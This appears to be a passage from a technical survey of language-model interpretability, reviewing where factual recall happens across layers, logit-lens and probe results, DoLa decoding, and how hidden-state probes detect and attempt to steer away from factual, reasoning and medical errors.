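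Results from other kinds of model are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces facts in four models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. All four have an early site at the last subject token, carried mainly by feed-forward steps, and a late site at the answer position, where attention dominates. But the effect of any one feed-forward or attention step is small, so the study restores several neighbouring layers at once, and a peak in the trace therefore marks a region of layers.

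Mamba, an architecture that passes information along the text without attention, fits the account less well. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) swaps the subject for another, such as Michael Jordan for Pelé, instead of adding noise, which avoids feeding the model vectors unlike any it processed in training. Mamba also has the early site, but none of its components is active only there. An early site can therefore appear without a separate storage component, and it remains unclear which of Mamba's weights recall the fact.

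How feed-forward weights store facts is also unsettled. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) accept that transformers keep much of their factual knowledge in these weights but call the method unclear. They build feed-forward networks to store facts instead of probing trained ones. *How Linearly Associative are Memories in Large Language Models?* likewise describes the mechanisms of storage and recall as still under debate. It seems fairly safe to say that middle layers at the subject token mediate recall in GPT-style models, but not that layer 15 stores a particular fact.

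### Encoded in the middle, expressed later

Middle layers can also encode attributes not requested in the prompt. In Llama models, linear probes recover related attributes of the chemical elements, such as atomic number and group, from these layers. The probe directions for different attributes overlap there and separate again in later layers, where the wording of the prompt has more influence. This is consistent with a process in which the model first combines its information about an element and only later selects an output.

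Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, instead probed the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained a probe at each layer to predict the letter of the correct option. Two of the benchmarks mainly test knowledge (BioMixQA on biomedicine and SciQ on school science), and two mainly test reasoning (LogiQA and MathQA).

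On the knowledge questions, probe accuracy rose through the middle and late layers in all three models. On the reasoning questions, it barely changed across layers in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, peaking between 0.29 and 0.34, compared with a baseline of 0.24 or 0.28 from always choosing the most common letter. Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly exceeded the baseline on these questions. Its accuracy began to rise around layer 20 of 28, a relative depth of about 0.7, and peaked 0.18 above the baseline on LogiQA and 0.11 above it on MathQA. On the knowledge questions, the same model peaked 0.69 above the baseline on SciQ and 0.22 above it on BioMixQA.

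The difference is plausible, since a model can look up a fact while it reads the question but may need to write out intermediate steps to solve a maths problem. The two groups also had different prompt templates, but the knowledge questions kept their advantage when Wang and colleagues ran every benchmark with both templates. The small gain on BioMixQA shows that question type isn't the only factor. Qwen2.5-7B answers only about 40% of BioMixQA correctly, compared with 95% of SciQ, so there may be less correct knowledge for the probe to detect.

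These curves show the depth at which the answer letter becomes readable, not the depth at which the fact itself first appears. If acetaminophen is option C, the model has to retrieve the drug and match it to the options before its hidden state can indicate C, so a probe for the letter measures a later step than a probe for the drug.

The model may also recognise the right option without being able to recall it unaided. In a separate test on SciQ and MathQA, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Accuracy fell by a median of 34.6 percentage points. It fell by only 1.2 points when they added "none of the above" as an extra wrong option. Models may tend to avoid that option, but the size of the drop suggests that they rely heavily on having the right answer in the list.

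### When middle layers favour the wrong answer

The results so far show the right answer rising in rank with depth, but Balogh's GPT-2 figures also included tokens that ranked first at some layer and lost that rank by the end. The opposite reversal happens too, and *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) examined it in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The test items are pairs of short contexts that differ in one detail, such as a negation, and share the same two candidate answers. At each layer, the logit lens gives a margin $m(\ell)$, the score of one candidate minus the score of the other. Subtracting the margin in context $b$ from the margin in context $a$ removes any general preference for one of the words:

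$$D(\ell) = m_a(\ell) - m_b(\ell)$$

For example, the contexts "The medicine is safe" and "The medicine is not safe" might each be followed by a question about whether to take it, with "yes" and "no" as candidates. If the margins for "yes" at a middle layer are 0.5 and 1.5 respectively, then $D = -1$, and the model leans towards "yes" more strongly for the unsafe medicine. If they end at 3 and −2, then $D = 5$, and the final decision is right. Deng calls this temporary reversal a wrong-dip and measures its lowest point between 25% and 90% of the depth. "Wrong" here means opposite to the model's final decision, but the models got at least 97% of the pairs right, so it nearly always means incorrect too.

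A dip could be an artefact of the lens. It shrank under a tuned lens trained on the test material but returned under one trained on general text. Deng therefore transplanted middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and let the model continue from there, which shifted its prediction towards the wrong token. In Llama, though, the dip in this test was only 0.023, compared with 0.72 under the logit lens. A reversal in a lens curve needs a causal check before anyone treats it as a real change in the model's prediction.

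To test whether late layers correct the error, Deng switched off the contribution of the last 15% of layers. Accuracy on the negation pairs in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. But 11% of decisions flipped in the third of items with the largest dips, and none flipped in the third with the smallest. For pairs that tested who did what to whom, 29.3% and 3.4% flipped. The late layers thus change the decision in a minority of cases, and the size of the dip helps predict which ones.

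None of these items requires the model to recall a stored fact, because the relevant information is in the prompt. The results also can't show whether the model often favors "ibuprofen" in its middle layers before settling on "acetaminophen". They do show that measured accuracy depends heavily on the form of the answer. On longer, more natural scenarios, Llama-3-8B got 54% of pairs right when it wrote its answer freely and picked a letter, and 85% when Deng compared the probabilities of the full option phrases. Someone who saw only the written answers would have attributed much of that gap to poor understanding.

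### Contrasting layers to improve answers

If the right answer gains ground late, the change between layers might be a better guide to the truth than the final probabilities. That is the idea behind DoLa, a decoding method that Chuang and colleagues introduced and Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) re-examined in *Steering off Course*. At each step, DoLa applies the logit lens to a set of earlier layers and picks the layer $k$ whose predictions differ most from the final ones. It then scores each token by how much its probability has grown:

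$$F(v) = \log \frac{P_L(v)}{P_k(v)}$$

Tokens with a very low final probability are excluded, since a rise from one in a billion to one in a million would otherwise rank highest.

Suppose the final layer gives ibuprofen a probability of 0.40 and acetaminophen 0.30, while layer $k$ gives them 0.20 and 0.02. Ibuprofen's probability doubles between the two layers, but acetaminophen's grows fifteenfold, so DoLa chooses acetaminophen. This correction depends on ibuprofen already being more probable than acetaminophen at layer $k$. If both had a probability of 0.001 there, the increases would be 400-fold and 300-fold, and DoLa would still choose ibuprofen.

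Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and on FACTOR, where the model has to prefer the correct continuation of a news text. Six of the ten show the range of results, as percentages of correct choices:

| Model | TruthfulQA, normal | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, normal | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
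| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

DoLa clearly helped Llama 1, the only family in the original study. Most other models gained nothing, and some got worse. These results use the best settings found for each model, so they probably overstate DoLa's benefit. Part of the original gain also came from adding up scores that were not proper probabilities, which can favour answers because of their length. Normalising the scores cut DoLa's result for Llama 1 from 0.64 to 0.52 on a second TruthfulQA measure, the share of probability on true answers. Without DoLa, the result was 0.41.

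When Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to plot probabilities layer by layer, the correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer. Neither answer leads before that jump, so an earlier layer helps little in telling them apart. Because both answers jump together, a late rise in an answer's probability is a poor sign that it is correct, at least in these models. Probes find a more gradual rise, which is consistent with this result because the logit lens can miss information that a trained probe recovers.

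### Reading storage off a rising curve

If lens accuracy at the end of the question rises steeply at layer 20, there are several possible causes, only one of which is that layer 20 stores the facts. The feed-forward step at layer 20 may have added the fact from its weights. Attention may have copied it from "Tylenol", where middle layers had assembled it earlier. Or the fact may already have been at the last position, in a form that the output head could not read until layer 20 rotated it. Because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, the fact can also remain readable for many layers that contribute nothing to it.

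The output head also affects the result. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the Pythia models throughout pretraining on whether they chose "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence. At step 512, early in training, a probe on the last hidden states of Pythia-6.9B could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. The information had reached the final layer, but the output head was not yet using it. This task tests grammar rather than factual recall, and for several tasks the gap shrinks later in training. Still, the result shows that a flat lens curve is weak evidence that information is missing from the hidden states.

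If a well-controlled probe recovers the drug at a given token from layer 12 onwards, the information has reached that token by layer 12, but the probe's accuracy curve doesn't show where it came from. To find its origin, researchers would have to intervene, for example by patching the attention and feed-forward outputs separately in the layers just before accuracy rises. The same limit applies after finetuning on medical text, when a rise at an earlier layer could mean that the model has stored new facts in lower layers or that it moves old ones to the answer position sooner.

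## At what depth errors become detectable

Probes tend to separate errors from correct cases best at about 40% to 70% of a network's depth, but individual results range from 20% to the last layer. The 40% to 70% range overlaps with the middle layers that recall facts at the subject's tokens, and it lies mostly below the upper layers where the right answer starts to rank above the alternatives. The comparison is rough because researchers probe different tokens and define errors differently. None of the models below is a domain-finetuned text model.

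### Where the probes peak

In the simplest design, the researcher supplies the error. For *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 questions about financial compliance, medical protocols and transport, each with one correct and one incorrect single-token answer. One question describes a retired 68-year-old client and asks whether to choose high-yield or treasury bonds. Marín appended each answer to its question and trained a linear probe at every layer to classify the answer as correct or incorrect, using the hidden state at the answer token. In six models, probe accuracy started at chance, peaked at 21% to 52% of the depth, and was 0.07 to 0.12 below that peak at the final layer. In a seventh model, accuracy was flat, probably because the tokenizer split some answers into several tokens.

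In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) also supplied the answers, using three chat models quantised to 4 bits per weight. On TruthfulQA, the good layers lay between 40% and 90% of the depth across the three models. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) mostly put a true or false statement in the prompt and probed the last prompt token. The detector in *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compares candidate answers to questions about school science and everyday situations.

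Two further studies probe models' own mistakes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used long solutions to hard maths problems, and *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) used calculations from company filings.

| Study | Target of detection | Model | Token position | Best depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marín | Wrong one-token answer, supplied | Six models, 1B to 13B | The answer token | 0.21–0.52 | Accuracy 0.74–0.85 |
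| Aiersilan | False answer or claim, supplied (TruthfulQA, FEVER) | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Last answer token | 0.41–0.53 | AUROC 0.90–0.96 |
| Aiersilan | As above | Qwen2.5 7B | Last answer token | 0.68–0.71 | AUROC 0.92 |
| Guo and colleagues | False statement in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Last prompt token | 0.44–0.91 | AUROC 0.82–0.96 |
| *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* | Wrong candidate answer, supplied | Llama 3.1 8B | Last answer token and answer average | Middle third | Right candidate chosen 75.6% of the time |
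| Subhnil and colleagues | Model's own wrong answer after long reasoning | Qwen3 4B and 8B | One token per reasoning step | About 0.65 | AUROC 0.81 |
| Wang | Model's own wrong answer, financial calculation | Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Average over the generated answer | About 0.67 | AUROC 0.78–0.79 |
| Wang | As above | Llama 3.1 8B | Average over the generated answer | 0.50 | AUROC 0.78 |

Marín also applied the logit lens to the same states, which allows a rough comparison between the probe and the output head. In the runs with the wrong answer, the lens favoured that answer most strongly at 85% to 100% of the depth, much deeper than the probe's peak. In three of the models, the wrong token was about 11.5 times as probable as the correct one at that point. But Marín took these readings at the answer token, where the model is already predicting the next word, so the high score may only mean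 that models tend to repeat what they have just read. It therefore doesn't establish that the late layers ignore an error the middle layers register. Marín acknowledges that the model may be conforming to the supplied token and proposes a control with an unrelated one.

### Why the best layer moves

Llama 3.1 8B appears in four of these studies, and in three of them its best layer was close to the middle. Aiersilan found it at layer 13, 15 or 17 of 32, depending on the benchmark, and Wang found it at layer 16. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, the best single-layer probes were between layers 13 and 16. The results are this similar even though the probes covered common misconceptions, financial calculations and school science.

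Error detection peaks at later layers in the Qwen models. Aiersilan's best layers for Qwen2.5 7B were 19 and 20 of 28 on the same natural-language benchmarks. Subhnil and colleagues chose layers 23 and 24 of 36 in Qwen3. These layers, like Goel and colleagues' two best for Qwen2.5-3B, are between 61% and 72% of the way through the model. The model family may therefore matter as much as the kind of error, at least for models of this size. A researcher who compared a finetuned Qwen model with a general Llama model could easily mistake a difference between families for an effect of finetuning.

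The evidence is mixed on whether the depth at which errors become detectable depends on the kind of error. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, a detector chose the right answer to reasoning questions 75.6% of the time when it used states from the middle third of the network, compared with 63.7% for the early layers and 69.5% for the late ones. On factual questions, it did best with all layers. But simple linear probes trained on the factual questions peaked at layers 12 to 16, almost the same layers as the reasoning probes. How well errors could be detected varied far more than the depth at which detection peaked. At layer 14, a linear classifier told correct from incorrect completions with an AUROC of 0.92 on FACTOR's expert questions and 0.61 on its Wikipedia texts.

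Subhnil and colleagues found that probe scores from a single pair of layers differed greatly between kinds of error. They had the model continue each failed solution from many intermediate points to see whether it could still reach the right answer. A correct ending stayed within reach throughout some failures but became nearly unreachable partway through others. At 8 billion parameters, the probe gave a correctness score of at least 0.5 to 47% of the failures that stayed recoverable and 81% of those that did not. A second probe, trained on success rates from those continuations and applied to the same states, reversed the order and rated the recoverable failures as less suspect. The two probes also differed in other ways, but the reversal shows that a score at a given layer depends on the probe's training.

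Error detection also depends on whether the probe reads the model's states before or after the answer. Before the answer, the states can at best reflect how hard the question is. On one financial dataset, Wang's probes reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.72 at the end of the prompt and 0.76 to 0.79 when averaged over the generated answer. Guo and colleagues always read the last prompt token, but in three of their four benchmarks the prompt already contained the statement to be judged. Across six models, their probes reached 0.81 to 0.99 on those three benchmarks and 0.71 to 0.81 on TruthfulQA, where the model had not yet written its answer. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so timing probably explains only part of this gap.

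Probes are more accurate on larger models. In Marín's three Llama models, peak accuracy rose from 0.74 at 1 billion parameters to 0.78 at 3 billion and 0.85 at 13 billion. Marín writes that the peak also moves deeper as these models grow, but the reported depths are 0.41, 0.45 and 0.35, so the peak is shallowest in the largest model. That model also belongs to an older Llama generation, which makes a trend harder to establish. Guo and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 are mixed. On one set of statements, the layer they selected most often moved from 0.71 of the depth at 7 billion parameters to 0.95 at 32 billion, but on another it stayed between 0.71 and 0.75.

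Many of these differences may mean little because the AUROC curves are flat near their peaks. On HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and hallucinated answers, Aiersilan's AUROC for Llama stayed around 0.998 from layer 12 to layer 24. On very simple statements, such as a country paired with the right or wrong capital, the best layer was 32 of 32 for Llama and 17 of 28 for Qwen, both with an AUROC that rounds to 1.00. Using one fixed layer per model for all benchmarks would have lowered AUROC by at most 0.02. Aiersilan tested each probe on about 80 items, which gives an AUROC of 0.91 a standard error of roughly 0.03. Comparisons between layers are a little more precise because they use the same items, but a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 is still weak evidence that one layer is better.

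### Averaging over all layers

If many layers are about equally good, it may be better not to choose. Guo and colleagues trained one probe per layer, took each probe's raw score $L_\ell$ before the squeeze into the range from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores over all $m$ layers:

$$\bar L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell} L_\ell$$

This average beat the best single layer in all 18 combinations of six models and three sets of statements, by 0.55 to 5.15 points of AUROC on a scale of 100. The single layer was chosen on the training data and tested on held-out data. The gains were largest on a set called HELM, where the choice of layer was often unstable. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best layer was different in each of the five training splits of that set.

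A simplified calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose that at every layer the mean scores for true and false statements lie a distance $d$ apart, that scores within each group have a standard deviation $s$, and that the scores from any two layers have a correlation $\rho$ within each group. Then the ratio of gap to spread is $d/s$ for one layer and

$$\frac{d}{s\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/m}}$$

for the average. With $d/s = 1.4$, $\rho = 0.7$ and 32 layers, the ratio rises from 1.40 to 1.66. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.88. The real figures for Llama 2 7B on HELM were almost the same, with a ratio of 1.39 and an AUROC of 0.836 for the single layer, and 1.66 and 0.877 for the average. If the layers agreed perfectly ($\rho = 1$), averaging would gain nothing.

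Guo and colleagues also fitted a separate weight for each layer, using a classical method that takes the correlations into account, but this made almost no difference. The mean AUROC over the 18 combinations was 89.62 with fitted weights and 89.69 with equal ones. With a sixteenth of the training data, the fitted weights did worse everywhere unless the researchers constrained them. Averaging over only the lower or only the upper half of the network also scored lower than averaging over all layers in all nine combinations tested.

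The probes read the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, and normally used the best head in each layer. In a control with nine combinations of model and dataset, using a random head instead changed the AUROC by no more than 0.7 points. So the signal is widespread within layers as well as across them, which is evidence against a single "error-detection layer".

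Averaging would also help if only a few layers computed the signal, so the result does not rule that out. Like a fact, the signal could stay readable in later layers that add nothing to it, and probes on those layers would score the same information with partly different noise. The full average is also not always the best choice. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* reports 75.6% on reasoning questions with six layers from the middle third and 74.0% with all 32, though its detector combines layers in a more complicated way. When comparing a model before and after finetuning, it is sensible to report the average alongside the curve, since a jump in the best layer along a plateau does not by itself change the average.

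### Errors in financial calculations

Wang tested three general instruction-following assistants, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on two datasets of questions about real company reports. Wang did not finetune the models, so the study shows how error probes behave on specialised text, but not how training on such text affects a model.

The first dataset, FinQA, consists of questions that financial analysts wrote about filings by S&P 500 companies. About 6,100 remained after filtering. TAT-QA added 1,138 questions, usually shorter and more direct, about tables in annual reports. For each question, the model received an excerpt, reasoned in writing and gave a final number, which a program compared with the correct answer. The models answered 60% to 70% of the FinQA questions correctly.

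Wang was mainly interested in confident mistakes. The model answered each question eight more times with some randomness, and Wang called an answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of these confident answers were wrong. The table shows how well different signals detected these wrong answers, measured by AUROC. The last column combines the probabilities of the generated tokens with the model's response when asked whether its answer was true.

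| Model | Answers | Probe on the answer | Probe before the answer | Output signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | All | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | All | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | Confident | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Confident | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Confident | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The output signals predictably lose much of their value on confident answers, because Wang selected those answers for their lack of visible doubt. The probes lose much less. Most of their advantage is already present before the model writes anything, so it probably comes largely from detecting questions the model consistently gets wrong.

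The probe's advantage over the output signals was greatest for calculation errors. For example, if revenue rises from 200 to 250 million dollars, a model that finds both figures but divides the increase by 250 reports growth of 20% instead of 25%. Among confident answers, the probe detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for the output signals. The gap was smaller when the model had used the wrong line or year, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 for the probe and 0.57 to 0.69 for the output signals.

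These scores are moderate for practical use. If a reviewer could check only 20% of Qwen's answers, sorting them by probe score would catch 45% of the errors, compared with 38% for the output signals and 20% for a random selection. On TAT-QA, Wang found no statistically significant difference between the probe and the output signals across all answers. The probe scored higher among confident answers, but with only 44 to 74 errors per model, that advantage is uncertain.

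AUROC starts at 0.67 to 0.70 in the embedding layer, before any attention step, rises until about two thirds of the depth, and then stays at 0.76 to 0.79 until the end. Roughly two thirds of the plateau's gain over chance is already present before the first layer, presumably because the words of the answer alone carry some information about whether it is correct. In a smaller test, a probe on a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3 still reached an AUROC of 0.625. Only the rise above such baselines can reflect what the trained layers contribute.

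### Moving a probe to other data

When Wang trained a probe on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, or the other way round, AUROC dropped by about 0.07 to 0.16, even though both datasets consist of numerical questions about company reports. The transferred probe usually did worse than the model's own output signals on the new dataset. Wang contrasts this with an earlier case study by Mirajkar, which reported near-perfect transfer in GPT-2 XL between two sets of artificial prompts, but templated prompts vary in fewer ways than real questions do.

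Probes can even transfer better between fields than within one. Marín trained probes on each of three fields and tested them on the other two. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.96 between finance and medicine, but only 0.52 to 0.74 to or from transport. Marín suggests that the financial and medical questions have a similar form, full of rules and numbers, whereas some of the transport questions ask whether a person needs to bring the car to a car wash. If this explanation is right, a probe that transfers well may be detecting the form of the question as much as the error, and a medical probe that fails in law might fail because the legal questions have a different form.

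The detector in *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* transferred further. Its first input is the change from each layer to the next, $h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$. The second is whichever of 128 learned reference points is closest to the state at the end of the answer, which keeps only the state's rough location. The third is the direction of the state at six layers, without its length. The researchers hoped these inputs would retain information about correctness while removing most of the information about wording, which ordinary probes tend to exploit.

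When trained on one reasoning benchmark and tested on the others, the detector chose the right candidate for 67% to 75% of questions, depending on the training benchmark, compared with 46% to 64% for a linear probe. The linear probe trained on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a scene, was right on 86% of HellaSwag questions but 46% of questions from the other benchmarks.

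The same detectors, trained only on reasoning, then had to recognise factual errors. One test was FACTOR, where the wrong options change a single fact in a correct text. The other was VitaminC, where the model checks a claim against a piece of evidence. The figures are percentages of correct choices by Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Linear probe | Full detector | Most probable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 30.0 | 51.9 | 57.9 |
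| FACTOR, news | 31.2 | 58.2 | 72.3 |
| FACTOR, expert | 55.5 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| VitaminC | 62.3 | 67.1 | 65.1 |

The full detector beats the linear probe everywhere, so reasoning errors and factual errors seem to share part of their signal. But on all three FACTOR tests, choosing the text with the highest probability under the model would have worked better than using the detector. The results are also averages over the three training benchmarks that transferred best on reasoning, which somewhat overstates the detector's performance. Finally, the detector only ranks candidates for the same question, while Wang's probes ranked answers to different questions, which is harder and closer to what a hospital or a bank would need.

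### How much the question gives away

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested how much of a probe's success comes from recognising hard questions, using 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3 1.7B correctly answered 62% of the questions about well-known facts, 33% of those about obscure facts and 20% of those about events after its training data ended, so a classifier could predict errors fairly well just by recognising which group a question belongs to.

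Kazei trained a probe on the last prompt token at every layer and compared the best layer's accuracy with that of four classifiers that had no access to the hidden states. These classifiers used, respectively, the question's words, simple features such as its length and any year it mentions, its subject area, and the group it belongs to. The probe beat the best of the four by 2.4 percentage points on all questions and by 3.0 on those from before the cutoff, but trailed it by 2.5 on the obscure ones. Accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between test splits, so these gains are barely distinguishable from zero. On the obscure questions, almost every layer did about as well as the best one, so any claim about depth would be meaningless.

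This comparison is strict because a person assigned the groups by expected difficulty. In the same setup, though, a probe that predicted whether Qwen would refuse or give a wrong answer clearly beat the question-based classifiers, by 7.4 points. The probe performed best at the last layer, just before the model produces the first word of its reply, and refusals nearly always began the same way.

Llama 3.2 3B was an exception. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, its probe predicted correctness 24.9 points better than the question-based classifiers, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen3 1.7B. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3 4B is larger than Llama and gained only 5.8 points. When Kazei moved Llama's probe between datasets without retraining, it kept about 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common outcome, while the probes for Qwen and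 Gemma mostly failed. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly. That training may have strengthened the signal the probe detects, but the models differ in many other ways.

Text features also do nearly as well as hidden states on long reasoning. Subhnil and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.81 with a small neural network that read the hidden states of an entire solution. A classifier using eleven features of the written text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78. Their probe for finding the step at which a solution became unrecoverable scored 0.463, while a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length scored 0.469.

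Answers that researchers supply may also differ in length or style depending on whether they are true, and these differences can reveal which ones are false. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* left out HaluEval because always choosing the shortest answer was right 95.9% of the time. This casts doubt on Aiersilan's near-perfect AUROC on HaluEval, and the long plateau there could partly reflect how easily many layers encode length. In a medical study, researchers would have to repeat such checks after finetuning, because if a model improves in cardiology but not in dermatology, its errors become easier to predict from the specialty alone.

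## Whether the answer uses the error signal

Even if an error probe passes every check on length, wording and difficulty, the model's answer may not depend on the signal the probe finds. Researchers test this by changing the hidden states and measuring the effect on the output. In the most careful of these experiments, changing the states just after an answer affected whether the model accepted it. Attempts to turn wrong answers into right ones by pushing the states away from "error" have mostly failed, but some were too weak to rule out an effect.

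### One number decides between yes and no

Suppose a model may answer only "yes" or "no" to the question "Does Tylenol contain acetaminophen?" In the ratio of the two probabilities, the sum over the vocabulary cancels, which leaves only the output head's vectors for the two words and the rescaled final state $h_L$:

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \frac{\exp(u_{\text{yes}} \cdot h_L)}{\exp(u_{\text{no}} \cdot h_L)} = \exp(m), \qquad m = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot h_L$$

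The model answers "yes" if the margin $m$ is positive and "no" if it is negative. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, call this the readout bottleneck. If $h_L$ has 4,096 numbers, changing it in any of the 4,095 directions perpendicular to $u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}$ doesn't change the answer, while a probe can use all 4,096. The state determines the margin and the margin determines the answer, so information about the error can be lost at either step but not added.

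An error signal in a middle layer can still affect the answer if later layers turn it into a change in $m$. The derivation also applies only to a forced choice between two tokens, not to open-ended generation.

### Wrong threshold, missed direction or no information

A model that says "yes" to everything may have lost the error signal in three ways. In a small example, the final state is two numbers and the margin is the first of them.

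The threshold may be in the wrong place. If true claims have margins of 5, 6 and 7 and false claims have margins of 2, 3 and 4, the margin separates them with an AUROC of 1. But all six margins are positive, so the model outputs "yes" every time. Subtracting 4.5 from each margin would make all six answers correct.

The readout may not use the direction that encodes the error. Suppose the states are (3, 1) and (5, 1) for true claims and (3, −1) and (5, −1) for false ones, and the margin is the first number. The margins are then 3 and 5 in both groups, so their AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold on the margin can distinguish true claims from false ones. A probe on the second number would separate the groups perfectly.

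Finally, the states may not contain the information. If the states are (3, 1) and (5, −1) in both groups, neither a new threshold nor a probe can separate the groups.

Villuri and colleagues looked for these cases by comparing the margin with a probe. In a logic task, the model read premises and judged whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions contained one edit, usually a negation, that made them wrong. In a maze task, the model read an ant's moves and judged a claim about where the ant ended up.

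| Task | Model | Forced yes/no answers | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Qwen3 0.6B | Always "yes" | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Logic | Qwen3 4B | 92% correct | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Logic | Qwen3 8B | 94% correct | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Maze, 2–3 moves | Qwen3 0.6B | Always "yes" | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Maze, 4–6 moves | Qwen3 0.6B | Always "yes" | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The smallest model's problem in the logic task was mainly its threshold. Its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on logical structures not used to choose the new threshold. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They brought the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and accuracy to 82%, while the margin's AUROC barely changed. The probe's remaining lead of 0.08 suggests that the readout also missed part of the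 signal, but in the larger models this lead was only about 0.01.

The longer mazes are closest to the case where the information is absent. The probe outperformed the margin more clearly on the shorter mazes, although both scores were modest.

One result fits none of the three cases. When the answer labels were arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, so it ranked the claims almost perfectly in the wrong order, which moving the threshold can't fix. Much of the probe's success on the logic task also came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe on states without the premises still reached 0.82.

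### Missed emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a general model's errors on medical text. Qwen2.5 7B read 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard, and recommended what to do. It flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), but a probe for hazards at layer 23 of 28 reached an AUROC of 0.98.

The contrast between these two numbers is exaggerated. AUROC and the share of hazards flagged are on different scales, and the keyword search that scored the replies missed many valid warnings. A better search raised the model's share to 73%. The probe's task may also have been easy. Physicians wrote half of the messages, and 66% of those described a hazard, compared with 6% of the real patient messages in the other half. A detector that could only tell which half a message came from would reach an AUROC of 0.83.

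Basu and colleagues then subtracted the average state for missed hazards from the average state for flagged ones, and added the resulting vector at layer 23 while the model wrote. At low strength it corrected 5 of the 79 misses and spoiled 5 of the 65 successes, no better than a random vector. At ten times that strength it corrected 19 and spoiled 4. This is a real gain on the hazards, but they ran no random control at that strength. The reported effects also leave out the 256 harmless messages, so the vector may simply have made the model raise more alarms.

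Another method amplified 20 hazard-associated features at layer 14 but changed no verdicts. The paper suggests that later layers compensated, but the features may also have had no influence to begin with.

### Steering away from errors

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests whether a strong error probe can improve maths solutions. For Qwen2.5 3B, the probe predicted wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95, while the model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The study then changed the state during generation:

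$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

where $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. At $\alpha = 1$ this removes the error component, and at $\alpha = 8$ it reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. Accuracy was 53% without steering and between 47% and 56% with it. In the 7B model it started at 60% and never exceeded 64%, but there the probe itself was much weaker, with an AUROC of 0.74 on new problems.

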